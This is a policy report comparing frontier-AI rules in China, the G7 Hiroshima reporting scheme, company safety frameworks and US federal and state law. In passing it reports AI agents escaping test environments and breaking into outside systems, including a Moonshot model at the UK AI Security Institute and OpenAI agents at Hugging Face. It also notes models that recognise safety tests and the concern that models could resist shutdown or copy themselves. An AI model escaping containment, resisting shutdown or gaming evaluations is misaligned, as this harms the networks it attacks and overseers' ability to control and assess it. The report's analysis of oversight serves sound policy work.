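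The newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover human-like interaction services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The final version may differ in detail. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that the two companies planned to disable their customisable human-like agents before the rules began.

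| Rules | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Offering a service to the public in China; filing and assessment if it could influence public opinion | CAC and its provincial offices, with other agencies | Warning, order to correct or suspension; fines under other laws |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Providing AI-generated content to the public, or distributing it on a platform | CAC, with telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | Penalties under other laws |
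| Cybersecurity Law (as amended, 2026) | Operating a network; no separate trigger for AI | CAC, police and other authorities | Fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and suspension of business in the worst cases |
| Human-like interaction rules (2026; details from the draft) | Offering a service that imitates a human personality; assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | CAC's provincial offices | Warning, order to correct or suspension |

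### Do the rules cover the capability?

The binding rules cover AI services offered to the public well, but they cover dangerous capabilities poorly. A chatbot can pass the CAC's review because it refuses politically sensitive questions, even if the model behind it is good at finding flaws in software. TC260's 2024 document told companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it treated these as long-term risks and included no required test for them.

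China's AI rules largely do not cover models used only inside a company. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore run a very capable agent on its own research for months without filing anything. If the agent broke into another company's network, the authorities could apply the Cybersecurity Law, which forbids such intrusions, but only after the break-in.

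The exemption is much clearer than the one in the EU's AI Act, which lawyers and officials interpret differently. It leaves less room to argue that the rules apply to a model during testing. The Standard reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, so such incidents are no longer a problem only for American companies.

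Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. In May, the CAC and the ministries for economic planning and industry had issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Under the policy, developers are to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision.

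China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its scope will determine whether it fills the gap on internal testing. A standard for agents on sale would not affect internal tests, while one for developers could require secure test environments before any product exists.

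### Can the authorities see it?

Filing gives the CAC information about a public service before launch, when it can still ask for changes. By the end of March 2025, it had approved the filings of 346 generative AI services. The EU has no such approval step for general-purpose models. However, the documents the CAC receives mostly cover training data and the service's answers to questions, which limits its advantage over EU regulators.

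Since November 2025, China has also required an ordinary company to report a serious cybersecurity incident on its network to its provincial office within four hours, compared with two to 15 days for a first report under the EU's Code of Practice. But the Chinese duty concerns harm to networks and data, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a test and prevents any damage does not have to report it under this rule.

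This weakness is common. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Company pledges are meant to cover more of what happens before release. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their work and study the risks of frontier systems.

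There is little public evidence on whether they have kept these promises. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared leading developers in November 2025 and found no public safety framework at several of them, apparently the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. All the American companies in the comparison had published one.

The lack of a published framework is evidence that a signatory has not kept its promise to be more transparent. It does not prove that the signatory broke its pledge to test its models, since the company may test them and keep the results private.

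### Can they act?

The CAC's main power is to keep a public service off the market or suspend it. It can use this power before any harm occurs, which the European Commission can rarely do. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew products before the human-like interaction rules took effect, which suggests that large companies take the threat seriously.

China's fines are small compared with the EU's. The maximum under the Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, about 0.001% of Alibaba's annual revenue of roughly a trillion yuan. The EU's maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, a share about 3,000 times as large.

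Suspending a service works less well against the risks that worry TC260 most. Officials can close a chatbot, but they cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A model used only internally has no public service to suspend. TC260 says developers cannot repair every copy of an open model, which suggests that the time to act is before they publish it. None of the four sets of rules requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before then.

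The government also wants companies to build and spread AI quickly. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that it gave more weight to development than to risk, in both practice and rhetoric. The CAC may therefore hesitate to delay a leading Chinese model over its cyber capabilities, even if it has the legal means to do so.

### Can the rules be revised in time?

Admirers of the Chinese approach point to its speed. The authorities write short rules for particular products instead of one large law, and they revise their guidance every year. Wen describes the pace as small, quick steps. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards were in force within another nine months. The rules on human-like services took effect less than seven months after the draft was published. Sheehan and Singer expect China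 to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

Critics object that China has moved fast mainly on content control. Sheehan and Singer, who see merit in both views, write that control of politically sensitive material has been the main driver of binding AI rules. They also found that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Geopolitechs observed in September 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and was using the yearly frameworks to keep its influence. That observation is less accurate since the rules on human-like interaction, but they too regulate what a public service tells its users.

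The two sides mostly agree on the record but disagree about what to expect from it. The CAC's speed is an advantage if it can use its filing system to test for cyber or biological capabilities. Companies already submit test results to it, and its officials can refuse a launch. But it is much easier to check whether a chatbot refuses 95% of forbidden questions than to find out how dangerous an agent is, and Chinese models have also learned to recognise safety tests. The Chinese government had also censored the internet for years before chatbots arrived, and it has no comparable experience with agents.

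The record so far supports the critics on frontier models. China had acknowledged in its guidance by 2025 that people could lose control of AI, but the mandatory standard for agents was still a draft in September 2026. Much of the new material is also voluntary. In May 2026, TC260 released guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a reference document.

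Chinese experts have proposed stricter requirements. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. Their November 2026 report had contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but it does not represent those companies' positions. If the agent standard includes such requirements and applies to internal tests, China could have binding rules on frontier agents before the EU settles how far its research exemption extends.

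### The dialogue with the United States

No Chinese rule gives the authorities information about models that American companies have not released. Yet China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. The United States has a similar interest in Chinese models.

Chinese and US officials discussed AI in September before a summit at the White House, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue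 amid AI tensions*.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue.

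The leaders met there on 19 November and discussed AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on minimum guardrails but doesn't specify them. The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

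These accounts do not mention a separate session in which experts compared tests or incidents. The leaders' conversation may count as the exchange due by November, but it is not the technical work that Bessent had described. Relations were also tense because the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips days before.

The alert channel could be useful even if the wider dialogue achieves little, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in the other within minutes. But Chinese developers do not have to report a dangerous internal test that caused no damage, so the Chinese government might not know about the danger until an agent had already reached someone else's network.

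## The G7 Hiroshima Process and voluntary company commitments

The Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States and Japan, relies on companies to describe publicly how they manage risk. It has no regulator and no fines, whereas regulators in the EU and China can punish companies for breaking at least some of their AI rules. Leading developers have also written their own safety frameworks, which they can change at any time. These commitments matter because most risk management is still voluntary.

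### From principles to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By December, G7 ministers had adopted principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

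At first, nobody had a systematic way to see whether companies followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, to find one. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the monitoring would cover only organisations that chose to apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer, launched it in February 2025 and published the first 19 reports that spring, two years after the Hiroshima summit.

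### Do the rules cover the capability?

The G7 aimed its original process at the most advanced AI systems, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The reporting scheme is much broader, because the OECD counts almost any system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions, and accepts reports from organisations that only use AI. Reporting organisations must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, so Chinese developers apparently cannot submit reports.

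By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Google filed in 2025, and an unnamed American entry suggests that it did so again in 2026. The other filers include the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

Meta and xAI do not appear in either year. Mistral, the leading French developer, pledged in May 2026 to file but had no report on the list six months later. No filer gave the UK or Italy as its country, although both belong to the G7.

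A company that completes the questionnaire still decides how much of its work to describe. Of the 24 organisations in Bogen and colleagues' study, 13 described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of specific models, and one focused on specific models. A developer can therefore complete the questionnaire without mentioning its most capable internal model.

### Can the authorities see it?

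The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incidents and the labelling of AI content. The OECD wanted explanations, not just yes-or-no answers, but set no format or length. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. The school's report was 14 pages long.

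The OECD (2025) found that many filers reported developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but nobody had inspected these tests. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire was so loosely structured. Bogen and colleagues add that companies were unsure whether to write about their organisation or a specific system, and whether to answer as a developer or a user of AI, so two companies with the same practices could answer the same question differently.

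Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little a complete filing may contain. Anthropic answered all 39 questions, but 36 of its answers refer readers to its Transparency Hub, a website about its policies. When the OECD asked how it tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development, Anthropic named a section of that website but did not describe any test.

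A regulator could learn from the filing alone that Anthropic uses incident reports to identify risks, teaches new staff about its safety policy and publishes a technical document with each new model. Anthropic had also agreed to exchange information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The filing did not disclose which dangerous abilities Anthropic had found in its models, how many incidents had occurred or what the company would do if a model failed a test.

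The linked website covers some of this, but Anthropic updates the site, so the filing is not a fixed record. A regulator who followed the link to the safety policy after February 2026 would presumably have found a newer policy than the one in force when Anthropic filed.

A company that files a thin report may still manage risk well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any developer, partly for its relatively strong transparency, although a regulator who judged companies by their G7 reports might have ranked it near the bottom.

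OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is fuller. In one answer, OpenAI wrote that it used secure environments for certain tests, particularly those of unreleased models, with precautions that included restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. It did not mention in that answer whether it cut the tests off from the internet. In July 2026, 15 months after the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A regulator who had read the filing would have known that OpenAI had security standards for testing, but not whether they could contain an agent.

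### Can they act?

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the filer comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true.

Under a "HAIP Brand", the OECD lists the organisations that file reports, and its main sanction is to remove them from that list. It may remove an organisation that supplies inaccurate information, acts contrary to its report, ignores a request for more information or goes more than a year without filing. But the OECD does not verify the reports, so someone else would usually have to discover that one was false.

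The annual deadline is easier to check. Nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no newer report on the OECD's website by the end of November 2026, though more than a year had passed. The threat of losing a listing does not affect companies that never file, and there is no penalty for answers that are vague but accurate. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, they met objections.

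This lack of power is common outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on what they found.

Reporting may still improve how companies work. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cites internal benefits that participants reported. Bogen and colleagues suggest that filing can push organisations with less developed procedures to improve them, and give larger organisations a reason to coordinate their teams. That seems plausible, but the companies that chose to file may be the ones that already cared most about risk management.

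### Can the rules be revised in time?

The OECD can change its questionnaire without waiting for a legislature. It launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris (OECD, 2026). The new version has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or use AI, and is meant to be easier for small companies to complete.

The 2025 questionnaire did not mention agents. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, companies report whether they limit the tools an agent can use, log its actions and let people interrupt it. They also have to explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable.

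Many questions now have boxes to tick, which should make the answers easier to compare. On test security, for example, a company can tick network isolation and limits on outbound internet access, details that were missing from OpenAI's 2025 answer. But it can instead describe its approach in general terms, and the OECD still does not check the answers.

The new version attracted more organisations, particularly in France, where ten filed reports in 2026 after none had in 2025. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. Of the 55 that the OECD named, only about 20 had a 2026 report on the OECD's website by the end of November.

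Almost 16 months passed between the two versions, long enough for time horizons to grow about 16-fold if they double every four months. The OECD still moved faster than the EU, which has not yet changed its computing threshold. But the OECD's task was easier because companies don't have to answer the new questions.

### Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

The large developers make more specific promises in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, most of which rest on if-then commitments. A company chooses a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and decides in advance what level of capability would make that danger much worse and which safeguards that level would require. It then tests its models and promises that if one reaches that level, it will add the safeguards or hold the model back.

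This is a sensible response to the evidence dilemma. People who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if a test shows that it has arrived. Companies also avoid applying strict safeguards to models that do not need them. However, the commitment depends on tests that may be unreliable.

OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (February 2025) gave a clear rule of this kind. OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and continue developing one only if the score was "high" or lower.

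About ten weeks later, OpenAI described the rule differently in its G7 filing. A model with "High" capability now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needed them before further development. The two rules might lead to the same decision about a particular model, but the later description gives no threshold score for the remaining risk, so more depends on OpenAI's judgement of what is sufficient.

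Other companies also leave such judgements to their own staff and boards. According to the forum post *All the labs AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind's internal councils approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by March 2025. Nine included capability thresholds. Nvidia and Cohere emphasized risks in particular areas of use more than catastrophes.

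Few companies state in numbers how much risk they would accept. A fully numerical limit combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{probability per year} \times \text{severity}$$

For example, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to an expected ten deaths a year. A company that published such a limit would give outsiders something definite to dispute. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scored five companies on how well they defined their limits for most risks:

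| Company | Limit in words | Partly numerical limit | Fully numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 90% | 75% | 50% |

These scores measure what the companies had written, not how safe their models were. xAI scored highest largely because it used numbers, including the benchmark scores on which it based its thresholds. An expected value can also hide important differences. A 1-in-10 chance of an attack that kills 100 people also amounts to ten expected deaths, but a government might worry much more about that attack than about a likelier, smaller one.

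Meta instead based its thresholds on the outcomes a model could cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive, but judged its threshold for adding safeguards too high. It was also unclear who at Meta would make the decision.

### Have companies kept earlier promises?

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's count. The original signatories missing from METR's list included IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

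The deadline probably led more companies to publish frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. METR had already counted 12 by March, so most of that growth seems to have come around the time of the Paris summit. These counts don't measure whether companies followed their frameworks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments that companies first made in 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme, then used public information to score 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft.

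A company that protects its parameters well but says nothing about it would also score zero. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot confirm many of the promises than that companies broke them. Unless independent auditors can inspect the companies internally, governments have the same difficulty confirming newer promises, such as the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

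### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained one of the strongest if-then commitments. In the May 2025 version, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

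Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may become less safe. Its new policy also relies more on public reports about the risks of its models, which outsiders can examine. METR examined the August report and found that it understated the company's acceleration.

Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The criticism is understandable, because the new policy no longer requires a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when a company has the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic also changed the terms on its own, so nobody who had relied on the old promise could hold the company to it.

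GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. This can be reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can already use an equally dangerous one. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them, because each later model seems to add little risk even as the total risk grows.

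A unilateral pause might achieve little, and a company can pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did with its misbehaving internal model. But Anthropic presented its pledge as a limit on its own conduct, then gave it up under competitive pressure. One case cannot show that all voluntary promises will fail, but regulators should be wary of relying on any promise that becomes harder to keep as rivals catch up.

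Anthropic has less freedom in Europe. It could withdraw from the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act would still require it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

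## The United States: voluntary federal testing and binding state laws

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, yet no federal law governs how they manage the risks of frontier models. Federal officials test new models only when developers agree. The binding rules come from the states. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. President Donald Trump has tried since December 2025 to stop states from writing such laws, although Congress has not passed a federal law to replace them.

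### Trump's orders and the White House accord

Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Under the order, a Justice Department task force would contest state AI laws, and states with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

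An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, was still in force almost a year later. The White House could also pressure state legislators directly. In February 2026, it wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. A Republican had written the bill, and a Utah House committee had backed it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

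On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. It directs agencies to create a framework for early government testing of the most capable models, which the order calls "covered frontier models". A developer can let officials examine such a model for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can therefore decline to give access and still release its model.

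Thirty days is enough time to run existing tests, but not to develop difficult new ones. The UK's AI Security Institute took five months to build its Zero Energy network, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, not counting analysis. Federal testers would need their tests ready before a model arrived.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of that work. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its purpose in June 2025. It remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American companies. That last task is in some tension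 with testing the same companies' models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Trump, which added promises about how companies run themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and gives the government no way to fine a company that ignores its auditor.

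### The FRONTIER Act

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon METR could barely measure. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

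In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Consumer groups and trade unions objected, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

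As many as eight House committees would have had to consider the broad draft, so the sponsors divided it into smaller bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill applied to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it gave the government an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the government would have to justify its order, and each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

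In August, after the break-in, Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and have a committee vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. He called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

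Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which weakened the case for compromising on preemption. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. For example, if federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, the July version would have blocked California from requiring a report within two days, but the November version would allow it. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him, according to Politico reporting cited in the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

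Trahan had not released the bill's full text by the end of November. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before January. If Congress passes the bill, Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

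If time horizons double every four months, they more than tripled between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Trahan's outline. The sponsors published their first draft about two months after the announcement. Much of the later difficulty was political, especially the dispute over whether states could keep stricter rules. More technical staff in Congress would not have settled that dispute.

Another House bill would make federal testing compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, and the agency could extend this by another 30 days. Companies would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. That would prevent an understaffed agency from blocking releases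 indefinitely, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the tests took too long. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 was a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch", and clarified developers' liability for harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires companies to disclose information, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

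A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. This includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. The developer must also publish information about each new frontier model on release, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who disclose dangers.

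In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. California lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. This is a sensible way to learn, but the verification is weak. Legislators dropped a provision that would have required independent audits from 2030 to reduce opposition, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

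New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor and legislature revised it to resemble SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and a higher penalty for repeated violations.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the full duties | A model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
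| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach but requires outside audits from 2028. It will be an early test of whether mandatory audits reveal problems that companies' own reports miss. But the results will come late, because the first audits will examine models from about two years after legislators began copying one another's laws.

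California has tried to build a supply of competent auditors. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. An analysis for the California Assembly, apparently of SB 813 before Newsom signed it, described two levels of assessment. Ordinary auditors would check whether a model met legal requirements, and specially qualified organisations could judge whether it went substantially beyond them.

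### California's plan for shutdowns and self-improving AI

After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, Newsom returned to some of the ideas in the bill he had vetoed. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites agents that defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons. In the order, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations, which he released on 18 November.

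*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan for the state, rather than each company, to set baseline safety standards. Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and develop reliable ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

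Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it once the danger had passed. In a fast-moving incident, this procedure is more suitable than a fine, but it works only if the company can stop the model. Companies would therefore have to test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

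The plan also addresses auditors' incentives. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want more work. State officials might instead assign auditors to companies, and could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

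Limiting self-improvement would be harder. Wiblin explains that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the risk became unacceptable, the state could cap that share.

The law would need a definition of AI research that companies could not avoid by relabelling the work, since the same coding agent might repair both a customer product and a training program. A cap on the share of chips used for automated research would also let the number of chips grow. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for that research, but if it expanded to 300,000 chips, it could use 60,000. To prevent this, the state would have to lower the percentage or limit the total amount as well.

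These recommendations were not law by early December. California's legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to act after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes that Becerra welcomed its standards, outside checks, incident reporting and shutdown power, but did not mention the cap on self-improvement. He also expects companies to challenge a new law on grounds of free speech, due process or the limits on California's power to regulate activity beyond its borders.

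### Would regulation help China?

The administration's case rests on international competition. Trump argued in the December order that American dominance in AI would strengthen national and economic security and that excessive state regulation was stifling the industry, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). If American companies spend months satisfying regulators while Chinese companies keep improving their models, the United States could lose its lead. It would then have less influence over how other countries use AI and might face more capable Chinese weapons and cyberattacks. Trump has also dismissed industry calls to slow down as a "conspiracy", CalMatters reports.

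A related argument is that 50 states could impose 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure relies on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI.

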